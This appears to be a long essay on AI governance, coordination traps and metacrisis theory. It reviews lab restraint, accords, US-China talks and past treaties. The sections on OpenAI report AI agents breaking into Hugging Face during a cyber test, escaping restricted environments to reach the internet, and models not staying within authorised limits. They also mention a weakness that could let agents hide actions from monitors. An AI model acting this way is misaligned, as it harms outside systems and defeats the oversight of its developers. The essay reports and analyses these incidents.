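Another invented example illustrates the effect on takeover. Suppose a healthy society could stop any AI system with less than 80 units of capability, while a society in polycrisis could stop only those with less than 50. The polycrisis would then change the outcome only while AI capability is between 50 and 80, because both societies could stop a weaker system and neither could stop a stronger one. AI would cross that range in about 16 months if its capability doubled every two years, and in about three months if it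 doubled every 4.7 months.

So faster AI makes single-cause takeover the larger worry, because AI spends less time at the level where a weakened society would decide the outcome. But if defences improved just as quickly, both limits would keep rising, and whether society was healthy enough to use its defences could matter for much longer. The AISI results can't show how close AI is to either limit, because they measure the length of cyber tasks AI can complete, not its ability to take over the world.

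## What AI companies and governments did when restraint was costly

If AI companies are in a multipolar trap, none will slow down alone when that means losing ground, and a company that has promised to slow down will drop the promise once keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the pressure against slowing down. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

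Restraint tests these predictions only when it involves a sacrifice, and a company that delays a product that doesn't work sacrifices nothing. Several cases of restraint in 2026 did involve a sacrifice, though it is often hard to say how large.

### A dropped promise and a refusal to brake

The best evidence for the trap comes from Anthropic, which had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got too far ahead of its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

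This is very close to what one would expect from the trap. A company far ahead can pause without losing its lead, while a company with a rival close behind feels that it can't, and a pause would probably matter most in a close race. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if the time had come. Withdrawing the promise openly was at least more honest than waiting to break it, although it also gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

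The American government also refused to slow down. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had rejected AI executives' calls for caution (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). A few days earlier, around the time of his summit with Xi (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

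Trump's refusal is weaker evidence of a coordination trap than it seems. A president who mainly wants to win and thinks the danger is small would race even if China offered to stop, so he isn't in a trap. Trump's stated wish to preserve American leadership could come from that attitude or from fear of what China will do. Showing that he is in a trap would require evidence that he would prefer both countries to hold back.

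### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release.

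OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. A model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's safety policy required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and the company complied. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

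According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest training run until 28 August. It then concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and announced a release that at first limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training.

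Late that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

These events contradict the claim that no company ever slows down alone. OpenAI had no agreement that its rivals would also stop, and in Astra's case it kept a written commitment even though doing so was inconvenient.

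OpenAI gave up fairly little, though. The two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days while a rival's models improved at the rate AISI measured for cyber tasks, doubling every 4.7 months, the rival would have gained about 13%. The true loss could be smaller, because other work continued, or larger, because the biggest run waited longer. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't end that line of models either, since AISI's December results include a GPT-6.2 Astra. These events are therefore still consistent with a more modest claim, that no company will slow down alone for long enough to lose its place.

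### Other reasons to hold back

OpenAI says it paused because its security had failed. Its agents were escaping during testing and training, so stopping protected the company as well as everyone else and wasn't much of a sacrifice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

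Fear of legal liability may have played a part. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. A new government task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force didn't exist until October, so it can't have influenced what OpenAI did in the summer, but breaking into another company's computers was already illegal, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that in July.

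Companies may also restrain themselves hoping to avoid stricter rules. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. But the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, so the threat of new federal law was probably weak. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects instead that companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

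Reputation gives companies another motive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that when new recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought right. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

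A company that slows down because it fears lawsuits or must compete for engineers looks less noble, but its restraint still counts against the strong claim that restraint is impossible. Ordinary institutions have changed its incentives, as a fine would. Schmachtenberger thinks such changes can't last. The evidence from 2026 can't disprove this, because restraint that follows an embarrassing breach may end once people forget the breach.

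A better test would be a company that holds back a model before anything has gone wrong in public, while a rival sells an equivalent one. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since the trouble appeared in internal tests, but OpenAI made that decision just after two incidents had made it look careless.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It had 1,224 signatures (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees argued that no company or country could slow things down alone. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated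 research*).

The signers didn't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had spoken to didn't want one, but that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. This is consistent with the signers seeing their situation as a stag hunt, in which each will hold back if it can trust the others to do the same. However, an endorsement requires nothing of a company until the tools for slowing down exist and somebody uses them.

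Competition law is one obstacle to a joint pause in AI development. It exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to produce less, and a pause might look like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, reports concerns inside the companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust investigations. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what they would allow. An article in Lawfare discusses an offer to halt development of a company's most lucrative products if competitors verifiably do the same. It argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

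An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities:

1. Companies pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Companies agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
3. Companies share one auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails its tests.
4. The law requires companies to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

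The legal duty should raise the fewest antitrust problems, since companies that obey a law don't need to make a deal with one another. Legislators could exempt the agreements from antitrust law. So a government could remove the cause of at least part of this coordination failure without first ending rivalry.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents might do beyond their assigned task.

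The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's estimate that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It also reports his warning that more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months.

Dario Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states where possible, although Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognised how hard it would be to verify compliance.

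Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Trump rejected the proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

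The newspaper had some grounds for its complaint. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and insisted that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States and its allies. These positions are consistent from his point of view, because a company or country with a long lead can slow down more safely. But a government has little reason to agree to restrain itself while its rival is trying to keep it behind.

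In September, Amodei said that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation and Anthropic's existing voluntary measures. The part of his plan that advanced fastest was admitting evaluators, which each company could do alone. A strict reading of the trap predicts the opposite, although admitting evaluators requires a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

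### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

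This voluntary promise has so far become more specific. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

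None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI, and an auditor is a small expense for companies of this size. The accord therefore provides little evidence about the trap so far. It will be a better test if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a competitor is about to match, and the board has to decide whether to withhold the model.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have cooperated more than Trump's remarks about brakes would suggest. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to begin a dialogue that would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before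 release. He described the aim as reducing shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings while the countries kept competing, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying more generally that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

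Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China objected, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute remained unresolved. Bessent also argued that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

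So intense rivals can agree on some things, but the United States and China chose measures that required them to give up little, since a warning channel helps both and neither president wants a machine to start a war. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement, as Bessent describes it, is wider, and complying could put a country at a disadvantage if a war came to depend on drones that react faster than people can. He mentioned no way for either side to check that the other was complying.

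Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles nine years later, in 1972. A wait that long would be very long at the current speed of AI development.

### Nuclear weapons, nerve gas and CFCs

Critics of the trap claim often point out that countries have restrained themselves over dangerous technologies before, usually citing the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and CFCs. Each treaty has lasted for decades, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI.

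In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, helped by giving countries without the weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. The spread was also limited because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in secret, and because many countries could rely on an ally's weapons. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left and built a bomb.

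The most powerful chips are somewhat like enriched uranium for advanced AI. Few companies can make them, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and hospitals and hackers can use the same model. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor example of mutual restraint between rivals, because it let five powers keep their weapons, with only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, and all five gained from keeping others out. An agreement to slow AI would require restraint from those in the lead.

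Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished in 2023. The convention gives inspectors access to chemical factories as well as military sites, and the chemical industry helped design the system. The result might have been different without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

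Chemical weapons were also fairly easy to give up. Soldiers can protect themselves against gas, the wind can blow it back, and the great powers had other ways to win wars. Syria, whose government was fighting for survival, kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies and armies expect AI to be extremely useful, so their temptation to cheat would be much more like Syria's than a great power's. The embedded evaluators could show that inspecting AI companies is possible, but they will need to detect training that a company wants to hide.

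The 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs is the most successful of the three. Every country has joined, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. A few companies made most CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and poorer countries got money to help them switch. Scientists can also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018, scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after the discovery.

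Phasing out CFCs posed little coordination problem for the United States. Its officials estimated that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, even if no other country took part. AI resembles CFCs in having few leading producers, and limits on chip sales could serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions on CFCs. But nobody has a safer substitute that can do what the most capable AI does, and secret training runs can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere, as CFC emissions can.

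These treaties show that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, but not that they are likely to do so with AI, partly because critics choose treaties that worked. Agreements on climate change, where substitutes cost more and the harm is slower, have achieved much less. The comparison is most useful for identifying what an AI agreement would need, such as a way to detect hidden training and some compensation for whoever gives up an advantage.

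### When a crisis produces rules

Governments often agree to rules only after something has gone badly wrong. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for instance, led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tension had blocked. Chatham House, a London policy institute, studied when a crisis has this effect, using published research and interviews with experts. It compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

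The financial crisis changed the most. Central banks and finance ministries used powers they already had, and the Group of 20 became the main forum for the world economy. A new Financial Stability Board began to watch for risks, and new rules required banks to hold more capital. Chatham House attributes this to four conditions:

- All the major economies suffered at the same time, so all had a reason to cooperate.
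- Experts understood how the trouble was spreading.
- Capable institutions existed before the crisis.
- A few officials had enough authority to act quickly.

Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, and it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a domain name. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, helped by a new national centre whose expertise people trusted. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or the plans to act.

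Covid-19 killed far more people than either of the other crises seriously harmed, with estimates of excess deaths between 19 and 36 million. Yet it produced only weak international rules. Governments argued about the virus's origin, many people distrusted the experts, and countries competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could advise governments but not compel them. A large disaster is therefore not enough to produce strong international rules, and the study warns that the same could be true for AI.

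The four conditions are plausible, but three crises are too few to establish them, especially since the researchers derived the conditions from those same crises. The claim about equal harm is the weakest. Chatham House writes that all the major economies had bank failures, but China's and Canada's big banks came through 2008 without collapsing. The pandemic reached every major power and didn't unite them. Cooperation may depend instead on whether governments believe they can shift the harm or the blame onto someone else, which would be harder to judge in advance.

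The study also describes crises as slow stresses meeting sudden triggers, much as the Cascade Institute does, but adds the more hopeful point that entanglement can create openings for reform as well as spread damage. These openings close as attention moves on and opponents regroup, so Chatham House recommends drafting agreements beforehand. Its example is the 2016 Montreal Protocol amendment on HFCs, the gases that had replaced many CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to sign.

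The Hugging Face attack met few of the four conditions. It did limited damage, mostly to one company, and no international body had authority over the company responsible. Chatham House's account implies that such an attack would lead to some national reform and little international change, as WannaCry did. The voluntary accord and the warning channel with China roughly fit that, though the channel is more than WannaCry produced. A worse incident might bring governments closer to binding rules, provided they agreed on who or what had caused it. If they blamed each other's AI, the incident could just as easily speed up the race.

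## Whether the framings help AI governance researchers choose their work

Jonah Wilberg has tried to turn metacrisis theory into a research agenda for AI governance. He presented it in a September 2025 talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance* (Wilberg, 2025), and then in a longer post, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, on forums that effective altruists and AI safety researchers use. He draws mainly on Schmachtenberger and aims the proposal at strategy research, where researchers decide which problems deserve attention.

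### Where Wilberg finds agreement

Wilberg's slides list five of Schmachtenberger's ideas and mark three as "already well-known" in AI governance: that humanity faces several catastrophic threats, that "Moloch" contributes to them, and that AI stands out among these threats. He notes that Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Dan Hendrycks, whose books and research agendas many people in the field have read, all discuss races between developers.

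A researcher who already believes these three things won't change her plans when she hears them again. So the proposal depends on the other two ideas, that civilisation as a whole is misaligned with human values and that the world needs a "third attractor", and on a stronger emphasis on how risks interact.

The slides also contain a useful correction to the idea of Moloch. Wilberg went through the 14 examples in Scott Alexander's essay and found three dynamics, which sometimes occur together, rather than one common to all. A perverse incentive rewards somebody for doing harm, as when a manager's bonus depends only on the release date. In a race, two companies shorten their tests because each fears the other. In selection, the careful companies go bankrupt and the careless ones remain, without anyone having to change their mind.

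The three dynamics are more useful than the single name for choosing a project, because each has a different remedy. A board can change the manager's bonus. Racing companies need a way to verify each other's restraint. Where selection is the problem, something has to keep careful companies in business, such as a government that buys only from them.

### The four priorities

Wilberg derives four priorities from the theory. The field had started work on all of them, and he names much of that work himself.

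Wilberg wants more research on how far AI amplifies environmental damage, unreliable public information and conflict between great powers, how far they amplify the risks from AI, and how other systems could become less vulnerable to AI. Toby Ord's risk factors, the chapter on complex systems in Hendrycks's textbook and Bales's threat model had already covered some of this. Wilberg calls the modelling of links between AI and other global risks relatively unexplored. That seems fair if he means measuring the links, since many people have already listed them.

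Wilberg's next priority follows from treating civilisation as a misaligned system. AI alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Like Schmachtenberger, Wilberg thinks this isn't enough. He counts the alignment of economic and political institutions as part of AI alignment, and expects AI safety to require significant intervention in markets. Some researchers already pursue a similar idea under the name "full-stack alignment".

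It is hard to tell what a researcher should do differently as a result. Intervention in markets could mean stricter liability, a tax on computing power or public ownership of data centres, and she would need ordinary economics to choose between them. She could also favour strict liability while believing that modern civilisation has been a great success, a view Wilberg thinks most AI governance textbooks assume.

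In the *Metacrisis and AI governance* discussion on the Second Renaissance forum, a college teacher who commented on the talk raised the more basic problem that calling a civilisation misaligned requires a standard of proper alignment. He asked whether any past civilisation had met that standard, and whether "civilisation" is a well-defined system. Wilberg agreed that the word was awkward and said he had changed it to "global system" in the written version. The new term avoids some arguments about where one civilisation ends and another begins, but it doesn't supply a standard of proper alignment.

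### Equal attention to authoritarian control

The third priority is more specific. Wilberg argues that most AI governance work, such as treaties, industry standards and model testing, aims to prevent chaotic failure. He wants equal attention to the risk that these measures produce authoritarian control.

This could change the wording of a law. Suppose a bill lets a minister block any training run that she considers dangerous. She could use this power against a reckless company, but also against one whose model criticises the government. A drafter with both dangers in mind might require published reasons, a quick appeal to a court and the consent of a second body. A constitutional lawyer would probably suggest the same safeguards without having heard of attractors, but some AI policy teams don't have one.

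Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, support the worry with historical examples. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This finding counts against assuming that emergency powers make people safer, though it doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths, since a struggling government may both use more of them and cope badly.

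However, Wilberg doesn't show that the two dangers deserve equal attention. That depends on how likely and how bad each one is, and on how much one more researcher could do about it. If 100 people worked on accidents and races and only five on coups, the next person might do more good by working on coups, even if coups were the smaller danger. Forethought, a research organisation, has already studied how AI could help someone seize power.

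The last priority is tools that help people make decisions together. Carl Shulman has promoted AI advisers for governments, Forethought has recommended tools that help groups anticipate risks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation works on AI that can help people cooperate. Wilberg would extend this work from officials and experts to the general public.

His model is Taiwan, which in 2015 used an online tool called Polis to look for agreement on how to regulate Uber. Participants could submit statements and vote on other people's but couldn't reply, which left little room for quarrels. The software picked out statements that opposing groups both supported, and the government used several of them in its rules. This is a good way to find agreement, but AI companies may have a different problem. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic already agree in public that the industry should pace itself, though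 they lack a way to hold one another to it.

### Is cultural change too slow?

Most practical objections to metacrisis theory come from commenters on online forums, not from published governance scholars. Some of these commenters are sympathetic to the theory. The forum objections carry no academic authority, but several are good.

One objection is that if AI transforms the world within a few years, a cultural movement that takes decades will arrive too late. Critics compare relying on such a movement to putting a patient on a low-fat diet during a heart attack. Defenders reply that AI may take longer than its developers expect, that culture can change quickly, and that technology can speed up cultural change.

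It makes sense for some people to prepare for slower AI, but work that takes a long time to have an effect is less valuable because time may run out first. If a cultural programme needs 20 years to work and there is a 30% chance of having that long, it would need more than three times the benefit of an equally reliable programme that works immediately to have the same expected value.

The claim that culture can change quickly is weaker. Slang can spread around the world in weeks, but changes in values take longer. American support for same-sex marriage grew remarkably fast for a moral question, but it still took 25 years to rise from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021 in Gallup's polls. One supporter of the theory concedes that most writing on the metacrisis hasn't taken short AI timelines into account.

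This objection is much weaker against Wilberg's other priorities. Writing a right of appeal into a bill doesn't require a new culture, and people can test a tool for public deliberation within a year. Wilberg himself separates triage from transition and long-term work, and says plans for the transition must account for timelines.

### One remedy for five problems

Critics also doubt that one remedy could fix many problems, because a reform that solves five problems at once seems less likely to exist than five separate solutions. Supporters suggest greater trust as one such remedy. They think a lack of trust holds back efforts to deal with inequality, nuclear proliferation, climate change and AI.

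Suppose a reform has an independent 60% chance of helping with each of five problems. It has only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of helping with all five, but on average it will help with three, and it has a 68% chance of helping with at least three. The objection therefore works only if the reform must help with all five problems to be worth anything.

The five successes might also not be independent. If the problems share a root, the reform will tend to succeed or fail with all of them together. In the extreme case, it helps with all five 60% of the time and with none 40% of the time, so it still helps with three on average.

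Helping with three of the five dangers improves the odds, even if any of the five could end civilisation. Suppose that each of five independent dangers has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and that helping with a danger halves that chance. One can then compare the broad reform with a specialised one that has a 90% chance of helping, but only with one danger, and repeat the comparison for a world where the danger from AI is 40%, the other four are 2% each, and the specialised reform is aimed at AI.

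| Chance that civilisation survives all five dangers | No reform | Broad reform | Specialised reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dangers of 10% each | 59% | 70% | 62% |
| AI at 40%, four others at 2% each | 55% | 68% | 72% |

The broad reform is better than the specialised one when the threats are equal, and worse when AI is the dominant threat. Another complaint is that talk of a metacrisis encourages people to treat all the threats as equal. Neither Wilberg nor Schmachtenberger says they are, and both single out AI. But the choice between broad and specialised work depends on how unequal the threats are, which the theory doesn't estimate.

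The comparison also assumes that the broad reform helps as much with each problem as a specialised one would. A general increase in trust might reduce each danger by only a tenth. The broad reform would then raise the chance of survival to 61% when the dangers are equal, slightly less than the specialised reform does.

### Problems without testable solutions

Another complaint is that metacrisis theory doesn't pair a clear problem with a solution that people can test. One commenter would like to see proposals like approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. It addresses a known fault in ordinary elections, its mechanism is simple, and a city that tries it can see whether it works.

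Supporters answer that important problems often aren't tidy, and that people who insist on tidy ones will spend their time on problems that don't matter much. This is partly right, since nobody could have run a trial of the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol named particular chemicals and set dates for reducing them, so everyone could see whether it was succeeding.

The movement's own projects are less specific. Perspectiva runs "antidebates", which aim to improve how groups reason together, and the organisation Life Itself creates communities meant to encourage cultural change. One supporter says he wouldn't credit the movement with any successes yet, at least by effective altruists' standards, and that it is mostly still diagnosing the problem. Euan McLean, who used to work on AI safety and now runs the integral altruism network, calls its principles "somewhat abstract" and hopes to make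 them more practical.

Critics also distrust any plan that needs large parts of society to behave differently. One contrasts trying to persuade everybody to stop eating animal products with campaigns that got companies to give up eggs from caged hens. The company campaigns only had to persuade a few hundred decision-makers. A defender replies that AI safety is also a collection of efforts, none of which would be enough alone. That is true, but researchers can test many of those efforts separately. They could also test an antidebate, for example by randomly assigning people to an antidebate or an ordinary debate and checking which group can better explain the other side's view afterwards.

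Some defenders have tried to fit the metacrisis into the framework that effective altruists use to compare problems. One gives it 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. All three scores are guesses, and the tractability score matters most. If the true score were 0.2, the case for working on the metacrisis would be ten times weaker. The same defender wonders whether the metacrisis is a problem to work on at all, or a way of looking at other problems. If it is a way of looking at other problems, it doesn't need its own solution, but people who adopt it should choose better projects than people who don't.

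### Vague language and older ideas

Many readers find writing about the metacrisis impenetrable. Defenders rightly say that effective altruism's jargon is just as strange to newcomers, but the solution in both cases is to explain the terms. The teacher who questioned the word "civilisation" has found he can do without most of them. He avoided "metacrisis", "polycrisis" and "Moloch" when he introduced about two dozen colleagues to these issues in half an hour with ten slides. If the ideas are just as clear without this vocabulary, researchers can use them without adopting it.

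A more serious criticism is that the community has no good way to sort good ideas from bad. Its members are unusually open to ideas that analytical researchers would dismiss, some of which may be valuable. But suppose that 10 of 100 new ideas are good. A strict community accepts five of the good ideas and two of the bad, while a more open one accepts nine of the good and 50 of the bad. An outsider who picks an accepted idea at random has a 71% chance of getting a good one from the strict community and a 15% chance from the open one.

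The open community has four good ideas that the strict one missed, so searching it can be worthwhile if somebody else sorts the ideas. Wilberg did some of this sorting when he divided Schmachtenberger's ideas into those familiar in AI governance and those less familiar, but an idea's novelty doesn't show whether it is true.

Others think the theory simply renames older critiques of capitalism. One commenter has friends who talk about changing the system, moving beyond competition, and the faults of economic growth as a measure of welfare, and they call themselves anarchists and call the problem capitalism. Wilberg's comments in the forum discussion partly support this objection. He says he left out Marx and capitalism because he was writing for a "rationalist" audience, though he considers something like Immanuel Wallerstein's Marxist analysis of the world economy crucial.

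He thinks the third attractor differs from earlier political philosophy mainly in its use of dynamical systems theory. Schmachtenberger's account of rivalry also covers armies and empires that had no capitalists, so the theory isn't only a new name. But leaving out the old name cuts readers off from a long record of attempts to replace or restrain markets. Anyone who recommends significant market intervention for AI safety should know how earlier interventions turned out.

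### The case against studying one hazard at a time

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes the opposite criticism, that the study of existential risk pays too little attention to connections between risks. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote the first version while working at two of the field's best-known centres, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that the most influential texts assess each of a short list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war, by whether it could kill everyone or ruin humanity's future.

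Specialists in climate change and natural disasters work differently. They divide risk into four parts:

- The hazard is the thing that could cause harm.
- Exposure is how many people or systems the hazard could reach.
- Vulnerability is how badly it would damage them.
- Response is what people do about it, which can make matters worse.

To see how this could affect an AI governance researcher's priorities, suppose there is a 10% chance this year of an AI-assisted attack that disables a program used by a hundred hospitals, half of which can't treat patients without it. The expected number of hospitals that have to close is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5, or five. Halving any of the three numbers halves the expected harm. Better safeguards on AI models would reduce the first number, and more variety in hospital software would reduce the second. Staff who can work on paper would reduce the third, and would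 also help when a flood cuts the power.

Cremer and Kemp give examples of risks that a list of hazards can miss. A moderate volcanic eruption could be disastrous near critical infrastructure. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth might do little direct harm, but if a war then stopped the spraying, the planet could warm very quickly. They would ask how much something adds to the overall risk, given the state of the world, and by what routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

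Some critics suspect that the current approach favours speculative dangers, because people can tell a complete story about how AI kills everyone with few facts to constrain it, while climate scientists have to fit their accounts to a large amount of data. Other critics within effective altruism add that disaster researchers gave up the hazard-centred approach decades ago, and that funders concentrate heavily on AI and engineered pandemics.

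Arguments about method, or about who belongs to the field, frustrate the people who worry most about AI. One complains that these arguments don't address whether AI is dangerous, and asks critics who think the danger is small to explain why, and those who think some vulnerability is more urgent to name it. This is a reasonable request, because a flawed method can still lead to the right answer. But the critics also have a point that the method affects which vulnerabilities people look for.

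The four-part analysis is more useful for some AI risks than for others. It suits cyberattacks, accidents and unemployment, where preparation can limit the damage. Reducing vulnerability would achieve very little against an AI system that could overcome any defence, and researchers would be right to concentrate on the hazard in that case. The field has also considered vulnerability before, as in Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition", which is a vulnerability of the whole world to many technologies.

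Cremer and Kemp's criticism supports the study of interactions but gives little support to Schmachtenberger's argument. They object to the belief that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt any technology that gives an advantage, which is close to what his story about the plough is meant to show. One of their counterexamples is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 convention then banned such methods. Research seems to have declined afterwards. Countries may have found weather modification fairly easy to give up because it had never won a war. Even so, theorists who think rivalry makes dangerous technology unstoppable would recommend very different work from those who think societies can refuse it.

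### Methods for interacting risks

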